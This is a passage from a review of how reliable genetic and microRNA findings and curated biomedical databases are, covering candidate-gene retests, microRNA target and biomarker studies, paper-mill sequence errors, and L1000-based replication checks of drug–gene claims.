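An earlier analysis had found that 25 well-known candidate variants for schizophrenia did no better than chance in the largest GWAS of the time, though other variants in some of the same genes had passed its strict significance threshold. In *No Evidence That Schizophrenia Candidate Genes Are More Associated With Schizophrenia*, Johnson, Border and colleagues (2017) therefore compared all the variants in the most-studied candidate genes with those in sets of other genes. As a group, the candidate genes were no more associated with schizophrenia than the other genes. A few did seem to be involved, but many genes that nobody had proposed as candidates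 had stronger associations.

Those few genes make the accuracy of a database harder to judge. A triple usually names a gene and a disease but no variant, so it can be true even if every paper cited for it is wrong. DRD2 may be an example in depression. If the PGC signal is real, a model that reports a link between DRD2 and depression is correct, but the older studies it cites concern a variant that failed the retest. As GWAS grow, more old entries will turn out to be true by chance. The PGC's later study, *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia*, included up to 76,755 patients and found 287 associated regions of the genome, so a gene picked at random now has a fair chance of lying near one.

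### What defenders of candidate genes say

Defenders have argued that large studies measure depression crudely, often by questionnaire, and so miss effects that careful interviews would reveal. Border and colleagues tested this with a simulation in which they replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports with random values. They still had nearly 100% power to detect effects large enough for a 1,000-person study to find. Restricting the comparison to people with severe, recurrent depression and people with no history of it also made no difference. Duncan and Keller considered the related claim that small studies succeed because they measure stress better. Better measurement could explain why the positive replications were small, but not why negative ones were so often published alongside a new positive finding.

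Another reply is that researchers haven't yet tested the right environment, which is hard to refute because someone can always propose another environment. Culverhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine financial stress, emotional neglect, persistent depression or stress over periods shorter than five years. Still, the 2003 claim covered stressful events in general, and a version that applies only to financial stress is a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Genes and environments may well interact, even if the particular interactions that researchers have reported are doubtful. Duncan and Keller think that gene-environment interactions are common. *Candidate gene-environment interaction research* (2015) urges caution about the published findings but calls studying genes and environments together a clear theoretical advance.

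The depression retest used a significance threshold about 60,000 times more lenient than the one used in GWAS, and it included repeat variants like 5-HTTLPR. It therefore avoids both objections that some defenders of candidate genes raised against GWAS, which were that the threshold was too strict and that repeat variants were poorly covered.

The strongest objection concerns ancestry. The UK Biobank analysis included only people of European ancestry, as did the final analysis of 5-HTTLPR and stress, because the other groups that contributed data were too small to analyse. Some associations differ between populations. Liu and colleagues describe one near the gene MPC2 that an Asian GWAS had detected but the PGC study had not. A null result in people of European ancestry therefore neither refutes nor supports a claim about, for example, Han Chinese patients. However, many of the original claims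 came from samples of European ancestry.

### Candidate genes that held up

Some candidate gene findings were correct. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, the most consistent include APOE in Alzheimer's disease, INS (the insulin gene) in type 1 diabetes, CCR5 in HIV infection, PRNP in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, CTLA4 in Graves' disease and F5 in deep vein thrombosis.

Several of these genes are directly connected to the disease. HIV uses the CCR5 protein to enter cells, PRNP encodes the protein that misfolds in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, and F5 encodes a clotting factor. These genes were therefore much more likely, before any testing, to be involved than genes chosen by guessing about brain chemistry several steps removed from a diagnosis.

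Some of the effects are also large. The Alzheimer's risk version of APOE roughly triples the odds of the disease in people with one copy. If about 15% of the gene copies in controls are a version that triples the odds, a study of 200 patients and 200 controls would almost certainly detect it at p < 0.05 and would have about a three in four chance of detecting it at the GWAS threshold. By contrast, in *TNF-α and IFN-γ gene variation and genetic susceptibility to type 1 diabetes*, Tavakkoly Bazzaz, Amoli and colleagues (2014) compared 248 patients with 118 controls and failed to confirm earlier reports about two immune-system genes. They calculated that they had 90% power for an odds ratio of 3 but too little for one below 2, so a null result from a study of that size is also weak evidence.

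Some drug-metabolism genes succeeded for the same reasons. The CYP2D6 enzyme, for example, turns codeine into morphine. People with no working copy of the gene make little morphine and get little pain relief. Researchers can measure the drug and its products in blood or urine, so they don't have to infer a small change in risk from a diagnosis with hundreds of causes.

A replicated association with one disease is little evidence that the same gene affects another. APOE, which is linked to Alzheimer's disease, was also one of the 18 depression candidates, and its association with depression failed to replicate, as did those of the other 17. A warning on the whole gene would wrongly cast doubt on the Alzheimer's link, and having no warning would leave the depression claim unflagged, so warnings have to apply to particular associations.

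### Old claims and new papers

Researchers have never seriously retested most recorded associations. *Recent human evolution has shaped geographical differences in susceptibility to disease* started from 7,072 gene–phenotype associations, of which only 890, about one in eight, had been studied at least four times. For the rest, the absence of a failed replication is very weak evidence that the association is real. Retests by GWAS also work mainly for common variants, so expert panels instead regrade the evidence for genes behind rare inherited diseases.

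Researchers still publish candidate-gene studies, and Liu and colleagues counted about 100 new ones on schizophrenia a year. The better recent studies use large samples. In *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023), Wong, Arathimos and colleagues tested 15 variants related to a brain signalling molecule that affects anxiety-like behaviour in rodents. In UK Biobank samples of up to 386,769 people, none of the variants had a significant association with depression, anxiety or metabolic disease after correction. Three variants from an earlier GWAS, included as a check, did replicate. A team with a few hundred patients could easily have found a positive result among the same 15 variants and published it.

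Reviews also repeat the older claims. *Major Depressive Disorder*, published three years after the 18-gene retest, cites an early meta-analysis that linked SLC6A4 to depression when explaining how the disease works. A text-mining program could turn that sentence into a new supporting record dated 2022. In 2026, *Pathways and Genetic Determinants of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* reviewed 31 genetic studies, many with small samples and findings that other groups had often failed to replicate. It advises caution in interpreting the associations, but does so in a separate paragraph before the individual findings, so a program that extracts one sentence at a time could easily miss the warning.

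## Cross-study comparisons and laboratory tests of microRNA findings

A genome-wide study can retest every candidate gene for a disease at once, but microRNA findings are harder to check in bulk. A person's inherited variants stay the same for life, while microRNA levels differ between tissues, change with illness, and depend on how a laboratory handles a blood sample. Many microRNA claims also concern what the molecule does inside a cell, which a survey of patients can't test. Evidence on their reliability therefore comes mostly from laboratory experiments and comparisons of published studies.

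Databases store three kinds of claim about microRNAs. Catalogues such as miRBase record that a microRNA exists, target databases such as miRTarBase record that it represses a particular gene, and disease databases such as HMDD link it to a disease, often because its level is unusual in patients. A model's answer about which microRNAs might help treat lung cancer may rest on all three kinds of claim, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

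### Which microRNAs exist and are active

A cell makes a microRNA by cutting it out of a longer RNA that folds into a hairpin. The finished strand joins a protein called Argonaute and guides it to messenger RNAs that match the microRNA's "seed", roughly its second to eighth nucleotides. Researchers usually find new microRNAs by sequencing all the short RNAs in a sample, which also picks up fragments of other RNAs.

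miRBase, the main catalogue, lists 2,656 mature human microRNAs, but its own curators rate only about 35% of the human entries as high-confidence. MirGeneDB lists 630. Its curators check each entry by hand for signs that the cell's machinery really cut the RNA out of a hairpin, such as precise cutting. Diener, Keller and Meese (2023), in *The miRNA–target interactions*, compare the two databases and put the true number at slightly over 2,000, including some that miRBase doesn't list yet. They also report that researchers have confirmed only about 5% of miRBase's human entries with a method other than sequencing. Removing an entry doesn't stop people from studying it. miRBase dropped miR-1273g in version 22, yet seven papers published since 2020 treated it as a working microRNA.

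Even a real microRNA may be too scarce to have any effect. Ataei Kachooei, Bracken and colleagues (2025), in *Half of annotated human microRNAs*, measured how much of a microRNA a cell needs before any effect is detectable. They built reporters, small pieces of DNA carrying a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. Beside this gene, they placed a site that perfectly matched one microRNA. If the cell's own microRNA is active, it destroys the luciferase messenger RNA and the light dims. A second luciferase gene without the site corrects for differences in how much DNA each cell takes up. Natural sites usually match little more than the seed, so the reporter is far more sensitive than a real target. In three cell lines where miR-21 was among the three most abundant microRNAs, its reporter gave essentially no light.

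The team then tested 20 reporters in three cell lines. No microRNA below 200 counts per million (0.02% of all the microRNA in the cell) produced detectable repression. Results were mixed between 200 and 1,000, and above 1,000 every microRNA produced repression, with one exception in one cell line. An earlier study with fluorescent reporters found a similar pattern, in which 80% of the microRNAs above 1,000 counts per million produced repression, compared with about 2% of the scarce ones.

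Ataei Kachooei and colleagues next looked up the highest level of each of 2,817 annotated microRNAs across more than 13,000 sequenced cell and tissue samples. They used a lenient cutoff of 100 counts per million, half the level at which their reporters had detected anything. Even so, 1,565 microRNAs (56%) did not exceed it in any sample. These microRNAs appear in the titles of more than 2,600 papers.

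MirGeneDB's stricter standard excludes most of the scarce microRNAs in miRBase. Of the microRNA genes in miRBase but not MirGeneDB, 66% never reach 100 counts per million and 27% never exceed 10. Only about 5% of MirGeneDB's microRNAs are that scarce, and these tend to have evolved recently.

A low average can hide a high level in a few cells. If a microRNA were present at 5,000 counts per million in 1% of a tissue's cells and absent from the rest, the tissue would show about 50. In roundworms, for example, a microRNA called lsy-6 controls the development of certain sensory neurons, although fewer than ten cells produce it strongly. Diener and colleagues add that a scarce microRNA could still matter if it binds an important target very tightly or works together with others. Ataei Kachooei and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a function for any particular microRNA, but they point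 out that most papers on scarce microRNAs claim a strong effect by a single molecule, in common cell lines where its level is known to be very low. A database entry based on such a paper is doubtful even if the microRNA matters in some rare cell.

### How an unnatural dose can create a target

Claims that a microRNA represses a gene often start from a computer prediction. Because a microRNA's seed is short, prediction programs assign at least one microRNA to more than 60% of human genes. To test a prediction, researchers usually attach part of the gene's 3′ untranslated region (3′UTR), the stretch of messenger RNA after the protein-coding part, to a luciferase gene. They put this reporter into cells with a large amount of synthetic microRNA. If the cells give off less light than cells given a control RNA, the researchers report the gene as a target.

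This test shows that the microRNA can repress the reporter when there is enough of it, but almost any matching RNA can do that. Ataei Kachooei and colleagues showed this with four invented sequences that don't occur in the human genome. When they added RNAs matching these sequences, the reporters dimmed strongly.

A simple binding model shows why the dose matters. If *c* is the concentration of the microRNA and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half the copies of a site, then

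share of sites occupied = *c* ÷ (*c* + *K*).

Suppose the natural concentration is a thousandth of *K*, as it might be for a weak site. The microRNA then occupies 0.1% of the sites, far too few to affect the gene. Mockly, Houbron and Seitz (2022), in *A rationalized definition of general tumor suppressor microRNAs excludes miR-34a*, found that adding a 10-nanomolar dose of one microRNA raised its level in cells more than 8,000-fold. Such an increase would bring occupancy of the weak site to 89%, and the gene would look like a strong target. A cell's limited supply of Argonaute keeps the real effect smaller, but it also means that the synthetic microRNA displaces the cell's own microRNAs from Argonaute, which releases the genes they normally repress. The cell may then grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the proposed target.

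Varendi, Mätlik and Andressoo (2015), in *From microRNA target validation to therapy*, describe controls that separate these explanations. Researchers can change a few letters of the binding site in the reporter. If the microRNA no longer has an effect, it was binding there and not acting through some other gene. This doesn't answer the objection about dose, because the experiment still uses the synthetic microRNA. To answer it, researchers need to block or delete the cell's own microRNA and see whether the supposed target increases. They can also cover only that site on the natural messenger RNA with a "site protector", a synthetic strand that keeps the microRNA off.

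Varendi and colleagues studied BDNF, a gene for a protein that helps neurons survive. Reporter tests with mutated sites had shown that miR-1 and miR-10b bind directly to the BDNF 3′UTR, but covering those sites with site protectors in cells changed neither the messenger RNA nor the protein. They suspect the protectors may not have worked. The result would also look the same if natural amounts of the two microRNAs had little effect on BDNF in those cells.

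The choice of reporter can change the result. miR-30a and miR-195 had no effect on reporters with full BDNF 3′UTRs, but both repressed a reporter with a 552-letter fragment in the same type of cell. miR-191 repressed the reporter with the long 3′UTR but not the one with the fragment, and in another laboratory's test it increased the signal from a reporter with a different fragment. RNA folds, so cutting out a piece can expose a normally hidden site or hide a normally exposed one. A database could include all of these results as evidence about whether a microRNA "targets BDNF".

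Negative results are also scarce. Kern, Krammes and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of human microRNA target pathways enables evaluation of target prediction tools*, used several prediction programs to choose likely targets, tested them with automated reporter assays, and kept both successes and failures. They confirmed 58.9% of the chosen targets for miR-34a and 46.7% for miR-7, so about half the predictions failed even with added microRNA. By contrast, Kern and colleagues note that 97% of the entries in miRTarBase are positive and that a typical paper with reporter assays validates only one or two pairs. Many failed tests must have gone unpublished or unrecorded. Researchers who study one gene at a time may pick better candidates, but that probably can't explain such a large difference.

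### miR-34a and the MRX34 trial

The most studied case is miR-34a, which has a reputation as a tumour suppressor, a gene that normally holds cancer back. This reputation is reasonable. The protein p53, a well-established tumour suppressor, switches miR-34a on. Early studies found low levels of miR-34a in various cancers, and many laboratories showed that adding it to cancer cells slowed their growth or killed them. By 2014, *Development of microRNA therapeutics is coming of age* described the miR-34 family as consistently reduced in a broad range of cancers.

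Mockly and colleagues argued that a tumour-suppressing microRNA, like any other tumour suppressor, should often be inactivated in cancers and should restrain tumours at its natural level. They compared tumours with neighbouring healthy tissue in 20 types of cancer, and miR-34a was not significantly lower in the tumours of any type. In 29 types, tumours lost the miR-34a gene no more often than they lost other microRNA genes. Some cancers do lose the region of chromosome 1 that contains miR-34a, but that region also contains CHD5, an accepted tumour suppressor, which could explain the loss.

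They then deleted the miR-34a gene from a line of colon cancer cells that earlier studies had used to show its effect on growth. The deletion removed 94% of the miR-34 family's output, but four altered clones grew at about the same rate as four unaltered ones. Treating the clones with two chemotherapy drugs that damage DNA didn't reveal a difference either. When the team added the 10-nanomolar dose of synthetic miR-34a to unaltered cells of the same line, growth slowed sharply, as in the earlier papers. A tenth of that dose had no significant effect on growth, though it still raised miR-34a more than 490-fold, compared with 4.7-fold in the cells' own response to DNA damage.

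This failure differs from that of the candidate genes because the growth experiment does replicate. Mockly and colleagues replicated it themselves, but they dispute the conclusion that natural miR-34a has the same effect. A database that scored claims by successful replications would score this one highly, because so many laboratories have repeated an experiment with the same flaw.

Their evidence isn't conclusive. Another group reported in 2015 that deleting miR-34a from the same colon cancer line made the cells grow faster, and Mockly and colleagues couldn't investigate the discrepancy because that group's cells have been lost. They also acknowledge that miR-34a might suppress tumours in cancer types they couldn't analyse. They accept that the miR-34a family has a function, because mice lacking all six members have defective cilia, breathing problems and infertility. But mice lacking miR-34a,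 b and c show no obvious weakness in tumour suppression, which supports their view.

Later papers have largely continued to describe miR-34a as a tumour suppressor. In 2023, *The Small RNA Landscape in NSCLC* still called its effect potent and predicted more trials. The same year, *A first-in-class fully modified version of miR-34a* reported that a more stable synthetic form slowed cancer cells but not a non-cancerous lung line. This reasonably answers the worry that high doses simply poison every cell, but it concerns miR-34a as a drug and leaves open whether the natural molecule suppresses tumours.

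Doctors had already tested miR-34a as a drug in people, using MRX34, a synthetic version carried in fatty particles called liposomes. According to Mockly and colleagues, it didn't reliably shrink solid tumours, and a second dosing schedule brought severe side effects without clearly improving results. The trial was halted. They say the lack of benefit fits their findings and that side effects are unsurprising when patients receive unnatural amounts of a toxic agent. But they also describe the severe reactions as poorly understood, and the trial wasn't designed to separate the effects of the microRNA from those of its carrier. The failure also doesn't prove that natural miR-34a is irrelevant to cancer, since a drug can fail because too little of it reaches the tumour. *Challenges and opportunities in microRNA-based cancer therapeutics* (Ju, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration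 (FDA) had not approved any microRNA-based cancer therapy as of April 2025.

### Markers in the blood

MicroRNAs survive well in stored blood, so after researchers detected them there in 2008, many groups looked for ones that could reveal disease. Haider, Baras and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of microRNA Biomarkers in Non-Neoplastic Disease*, reviewed 104 such papers on 57 diseases other than cancer, some of which they found through HMDD. The median study had 69 participants. Fifteen of the diseases had at least two studies to compare, which together reported 180 markers. Only 21 (12%) replicated in the same disease, and 8 (4%) went up in one study and down in another.

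Many of the 88% of markers that were not reported again were probably never retested, because more than half of the 104 studies measured only a few preselected microRNAs, about four on average. Of the 29 markers that were reported again, 21 agreed in direction. That is more than the half expected by chance, but a marker that has the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time is of little use for diagnosis.

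Leidner, Li and Thompson (2013), in *Dampening Enthusiasm for Circulating MicroRNA in Breast Cancer*, largely avoided the problem of preselection by comparing studies that had measured hundreds of microRNAs at once. Five earlier studies of this kind had reported 158 candidate markers for breast cancer. Sixteen appeared in two studies, and none appeared in more than two. The team counted six of the sixteen as agreeing in direction and ten as contradictory, which is no better than chance. However, one of the ten, miR-155, was lower in patients in both of the broad studies that reported it, so a stricter count would be seven agreeing and nine contradictory. Two smaller studies had found miR-155 raised. Similarly, three smaller studies found miR-21 raised, while one broad study found it lower.

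The team then ran an experiment that closely matched one of the five, by Zhao and colleagues. Both used plasma from 20 patients and 20 healthy women and measured the same 1,145 microRNAs on the same commercial chip. The changes in the two studies had practically no correlation (−0.024), although a microRNA that rose in one should have tended to rise in the other if both had detected the same disease signal.

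| Comparison | Markers reported | Same direction in another study | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 diseases other than cancer (Haider and colleagues) | 180 | 21 | 8 |
| Five earlier breast cancer studies | 158 | 6 | 10 |
| Leidner and colleagues' best markers, checked in Zhao and colleagues' data | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' best markers, checked in Leidner and colleagues' data | 26 | 0 | 3 |

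The last two rows count only differences that were significant in both datasets. One table in the paper by Leidner and colleagues seems to have its fold changes in the wrong rows. For example, it lists miR-1197 as lower in patients, although the group averages show a large rise. The averages confirm two of the reversals, for miR-1304 and miR-377.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. Leidner and colleagues analysed 522 microRNAs after removing unsuitable ones, and about 26 of those would be expected to pass p < 0.05 by chance. With 20 patients in each study, real but modest differences could also appear in one and not the other. The experiment shows that a significant result from one such study is very weak evidence for a marker, but it doesn't prove that breast cancer leaves no microRNA signal in the blood.

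### Blood cells and faulty yardsticks

Many supposed tumour markers come from blood cells. Red cells contain large amounts of miR-451a, miR-16, miR-486-5p and miR-92a, which spill into the sample if cells burst during collection. Even damage too slight to see can raise their levels several-fold. Clotting also releases microRNAs from platelets, so serum (the fluid left after blood clots) gives different readings from plasma (the fluid of unclotted blood). If a hospital's patient samples wait longer or get rougher handling than its control samples, the resulting difference in microRNA levels can look like a sign of disease.

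Haider and colleagues cite an analysis in which 47 of 79 reported blood markers for solid tumours were abundant in blood cells. Leidner and colleagues excluded 140 blood-cell microRNAs before analysing their own data. This removed four of the six breast cancer markers that earlier studies had agreed on, so even that agreement may have come from blood cells. A fifth was too scarce to measure reliably, and the sixth, miR-31, showed no significant difference.

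The other main source of error is normalisation, in which researchers divide each measurement by a reference to correct for differences in the amount of RNA they extracted. Suppose a microRNA is at the same level in patients and controls, and the researchers use miR-16 as the reference. If red cells burst in the patients' samples and raise miR-16 fourfold, the patients' ratio falls to a quarter of the controls', and the researchers would wrongly report that the microRNA is 75% lower in disease.

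Seven of the ten smaller breast cancer studies that Leidner and colleagues reviewed used miR-16 as a reference. Haider and colleagues found nine studies that did so, although other papers had reported miR-16 itself as a marker for about ten diseases. Another 19 studies of serum or plasma used RNU6B, an RNA that doesn't naturally occur in those fluids and breaks down in storage. A better method is to add a known amount of a roundworm microRNA before extraction. This corrects for losses in the laboratory but not for burst cells, which need a separate test. Even good normalisation may not be enough. Haider and colleagues found that papers with acceptable methods reported biologically plausible markers about as often as papers with poor methods.

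These problems persist in lung cancer research. *Circulating MicroRNAs in non-small cell lung cancer* (Augustin, Birceanu and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of studies with inconsistent methods and results. The review reports that neither the FDA nor its European counterpart has approved a blood microRNA test for any cancer. Laboratory platforms give similar results for abundant microRNAs but different results for scarce ones, which include most of the cancer-specific candidates. The review is narrative, so it can't show what share of the published markers failed.

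Augustin and colleagues single out two better-developed tests. The miR-Test measures 34 microRNAs in serum, and its developers validated it in more than 1,000 people in a screening programme and then standardised each laboratory step. miRisk combines five microRNAs from whole blood to predict survival in patients treated with immunotherapy. Its accuracy at six months, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 in the patients used to build it and 0.71 in a separate group of 99. A drop like this is normal, and the second figure is the more reliable estimate.

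Patients with a high miRisk score in that separate group died at 2.4 times the rate of the others. In 139 patients who also received chemotherapy, the ratio was 1.36 and not significant. Augustin and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the score predicts response to immunotherapy in particular, but the two ratios are too imprecise to show this. Given the published uncertainty, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five if the true ratios were the same.

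### Markers that held up

The most reliable markers are concentrated in particular organs or tissues. miR-122 is specific to the liver, and nine studies found it raised in the blood of people with liver damage. miR-1, miR-133a and miR-499 are abundant in muscle, including heart muscle, and rose consistently after heart attacks and other heart injuries. Like the candidate genes that survived retesting, these markers are directly connected to the condition. Damaged cells leak their contents into the blood, where a microRNA that few other cells make stands out.

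Haider and colleagues compare microRNA markers such as miR-122 to standard blood tests for liver enzymes or troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. Like those tests, the markers indicate which organ is damaged but not why. miR-122 rises in hepatitis B and C, and also in sepsis and heart attacks, which can injure the liver. If a database correctly links miR-122 to heart attacks and a model repeats that link, a reader might still wrongly conclude that miR-122 comes from the heart.

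Other microRNAs respond to so many conditions that a link to any one disease means little. Papers have proposed miR-21, miR-16, miR-146a, miR-155, miR-126 and miR-223 as markers for at least nine diseases each. Haider and colleagues found miR-21 in every cell type they examined. Augustin and colleagues cite pooled studies in which high miR-21 predicts shorter survival with lung cancer, so it may still help predict a patient's prognosis. But miR-21 is also raised in other cancers and in inflammatory and heart disease, so a raised level can't show that someone has lung cancer.

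### Wrong sequences and paper mills

Some papers describe experiments that could not have worked as reported. Studies of single genes and microRNAs rely on short synthetic strands of DNA or RNA, and authors normally print their sequences. A reviewer can't tell which gene a sequence matches just by reading it. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022) checked published sequences with Seek & Blastn, a program that team members Jennifer Byrne and Cyril Labbé had helped develop. The program extracts each sequence from a paper, searches for the gene it matches, and flags the paper if the match contradicts the paper's description. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand.

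A research team used a program to screen more than 11,700 papers for wrong sequences. The program flagged 3,423, and a manual check confirmed errors in 712 of them, or 21%. A curator who rejected every flagged paper would therefore discard about four without a confirmed error for every one with a confirmed error. The program's rate of missed errors is unknown because the team checked only flagged papers by hand.

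The share of papers with a wrong sequence depended heavily on which papers the team screened. Among 174 papers on switching off one of 17 genes in cancer cells, 43% had a wrong sequence, but the team had chosen most of those genes because earlier checks had found suspicious papers about them. Of 163 papers on miR-145, at least 31 (19%) had one. The team also screened everything *Gene* published from 2007 to 2018 and all the open-access papers in *Oncology Reports* from 2014 to 2018. The rates there, 1.7% and 11.5%, are a better guide to ordinary journals.

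Some of the errors undermine the whole experiment. In 31 of the gene-silencing papers, the control strand, which shouldn't affect any gene, matched a gene called TPD52L2. These experiments therefore compared cells with one gene silenced to cells with another silenced. Most of the other errors were in primers, the strands researchers use to measure a gene's activity, so a study with the wrong primers may report precise results for a gene it didn't measure.

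Byrne, Labbé and their colleagues suspect that some of these papers came from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fraudulent manuscripts to sell to researchers. Their reasons include near-identical layouts, superficial explanations for the choice of gene, and the same wrong sequence appearing in papers on different genes. But a wrong sequence isn't proof of fraud. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the right gene in another species, usually the rat or mouse, which could easily be an honest mix-up. Errors also occur in prestigious journals. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* examined 42 papers from 2020 in *Oncogene*, mostly on microRNAs and circular RNAs, and found at least one wrong sequence in half of them, although only 4% of all the sequences were wrong. Checking sequences would also miss paper-mill manuscripts whose sequences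 were copied correctly.

Park and colleagues looked for the 712 papers in five gene databases that rely on text mining and found between 1 and 207 of them in each, with the most in databases of microRNA functions. By March 2021, other publications had cited the papers more than 17,000 times, while journals had retracted only 11 of them. Most of the retraction notices didn't mention the wrong sequences.

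Corrections can also take years. In March 2021, *Analytical Cellular Pathology* published a paper claiming that miR-520a suppresses lung cancer by acting on the gene RRM2. The journal retracted it in January 2026, partly because the primers matched miR-506 rather than miR-520a (*RETRACTION*, 2026). The paper carried no warning for almost five years, during which a curator or text-mining program could have recorded its claim.

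## Testing database entries in bulk against automated experiments

Checking papers one at a time, as researchers did to find the wrong gene sequences, is too slow for a database with a million entries. For some kinds of claim, a faster method is to have a computer match entries to the results of experiments that robots have already run on thousands of drugs and genes.

### Drug–gene claims and the L1000 experiments

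The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) stores claims that curators take from papers, such as "benzo(a)pyrene decreases expression of SLC22A3". *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared these claims with data from L1000. This US government programme exposed human cell lines to nearly 20,000 drugs and other small molecules and measured how gene activity changed.

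In June 2016, CTD had more than 1.26 million drug–gene claims. The team kept the 239,713 in which a drug raises or lowers a gene's messenger RNA in humans, and found L1000 results for 51,292 of them. These claims came from 3,363 papers. A search for papers mentioning L1000 returned none of them.

L1000 typically tested a drug's effect on a gene under dozens of combinations of cell line, dose and duration. Each combination has a z-score, which is positive if the gene's activity rose and negative if it fell. The team combined the *k* scores for each drug and gene into one:

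Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) ÷ √k.

A claim counted as replicated if the sign of Z matched the direction in CTD. Effect size wasn't a criterion because the claims didn't include it.

The directions matched for 55.6% of the claims. To estimate the match rate expected by chance, the team shuffled the L1000 results among the claims 100,000 times, and got 50.3%. The chance rate is close to one half because there are only two directions. If a share *a* of the claims are of an increase and a share *b* of the L1000 results are positive, random pairing produces a match with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is only 52% even if both shares are 60%.

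Many of the L1000 results were too inconsistent to test the claims. For 59% of the claims, the confidence interval for Z included zero, and the match rate was 52.2%. For the 21,181 claims where the effect held across conditions, the match rate was 60.4%. Among those, claims from a single paper matched 60.1% of the time.

Danchev and colleagues express these rates as a relative replication increase, which is (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ chance rate. Among single-paper claims, 60.1% matched, compared with about 50.5% expected by chance, so the increase was 19.0%. If every claim had matched, it would have been about 100%.

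| Support in the literature | Claims | Average supporting papers | Relative replication increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | 6.9 | 45.5% (21.8–74.2%) |
| High | 1,083 | 3.3 | 34.5% (20.2–50.3%) |
| Moderate | 3,743 | about 2 | 16.2% (9.8–22.9%) |
| Low | 46,064 | mostly 1 | 19.0% (16.9–21.2%) |

The second column counts all claims, while the last uses only those with a consistent L1000 effect. Claims with about two papers did no better than claims with one, but claims with three or more did better. Few claims have that many, since 89% rest on a single paper.

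Claims that later gained high or very high support may have been more reliable even before the extra papers were published. When the team looked only at the first paper on each of these claims, the match rate was already 72.0%. Researchers may have followed up the stronger findings, or tried to follow up weak ones and left the failures unpublished.

### What a 60% match can mean

A match rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are right, because L1000 also makes mistakes. Suppose a share *p* of the claims and a share *q* of the L1000 results have the right direction, and the errors are independent. Then

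match rate = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If L1000 were never wrong, a match rate of 60.1% would mean that 60.1% of single-paper claims had the right direction. If L1000 were right 80% of the time, the same match rate would mean that 67% of the claims did, and if it were right only 60% of the time, essentially all of them would have to.

The claims that later gained strong support narrow this range. They matched L1000 72% of the time, so L1000 must have been right at least 72% of the time on those claims. If it was at least that accurate on single-paper claims too, between 60% and 73% of them have the right direction, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

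L1000 may well be less accurate on single-paper claims, though, if those claims involve weaker effects. In *Chem-PerturBridge*, Szalata, Novitskaia and colleagues (2026) compared L1000 results with those from other automated datasets for the same compound, cell type and treatment time, at a similar dose. Agreement between datasets rose with the strength of the compound's effect. The datasets agreed only weakly on which genes changed most and by how much, but when a gene changed significantly in both, they usually agreed on the direction of change, so Danchev and colleagues were right to rely on direction. Szalata and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found weak reproducibility within and between versions of the Connectivity Map, the project that L1000 belongs to.

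The match rate could also make the literature look more reliable than it is, because some genes respond in much the same way to almost anything. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations*, found that guessing each gene's usual response was a better way to predict whether it would change than any of the existing AI systems they tested. Those experiments mostly involved switching genes off, but the same problem could arise with drugs. If many toxic chemicals raise a certain gene, a paper's claim that a particular drug raises it will match L1000, even though the match is little evidence about that drug. Shuffling results across all the genes doesn't correct for this.

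A mismatch doesn't show that the original experiment was wrong. A drug might raise a gene's expression in liver tissue and lower it in the cell lines used in L1000. Danchev and colleagues say they tested the broad claim, not the experiment behind it. Grounding often depends on the broad claim, because a triple leaves out the cell type and dose.

### When papers agree with one another

Published findings on these claims agree on direction 93% of the time, but most claims have only one paper, so no other paper could contradict it. Pairs of papers on the same claim are more informative. Pairs with at least one author in common agreed 98.9% of the time and pairs with none agreed 88.9% of the time, so disagreement was about ten times as common between independent teams. Papers with shared authors may genuinely agree because they use the same cells and methods, or researchers may be reluctant to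 publish results that contradict their own.

The team tested whether independence predicts replication, using 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in L1000. To score author independence for a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of distinct authors for each pair of papers, then subtracted the average from one. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high at the top of this scale as at the bottom. Independence of methods had almost the same effect. Centralization, meaning that a few researchers wrote most of the papers on a claim, lowered the odds by nearly two thirds.

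A claim supported by many papers from a centralized group was predicted to be about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by one paper. This fits the earlier calculation that copies of a finding add no evidence. A system that has paper identifiers could look up each paper's authors and give less weight to papers from overlapping teams.

### A probability for each claim

Two members of the team later helped build a system that estimates how likely each published claim is to be right. The researchers took claims that one gene raises or lowers another's activity and compared them with L1000 experiments that made cells overproduce the first gene's product. Two text-mining programs had extracted the claims from abstracts. One program was about 95% accurate. The other covered far more claims but was only about 25% accurate, and an expert judged all 150 of its claims about one well-known pair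 of genes to be wrong or ambiguous.

The system first predicts whether the effect exists, based on the two genes' places in the network of published claims. For effects that exist, it then estimates the probability that each paper has the direction right, using features such as how many separate research communities have studied the effect and how much their authors, institutions and references overlap. Finally, it combines the papers with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Suppose two papers report that gene A raises gene B, each with a 60% chance of being right, and a third reports that A lowers B, with an 80% chance. The weight for "raises" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072, and the weight for "lowers" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The probability that A raises B is only 36%, even though two of the three papers report that it does.

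The researchers measured accuracy by how often the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. With the more accurate text-mining program, the system scored 0.77 for whether a paper had the direction right and 0.67 for the combined direction, on claims it hadn't been trained on. It scored only 0.58 for whether the effect existed. Scores like these could help a database rank papers that disagree about direction. They would be much less useful for a link such as that between gene X and depression, where the question is whether there is any effect.

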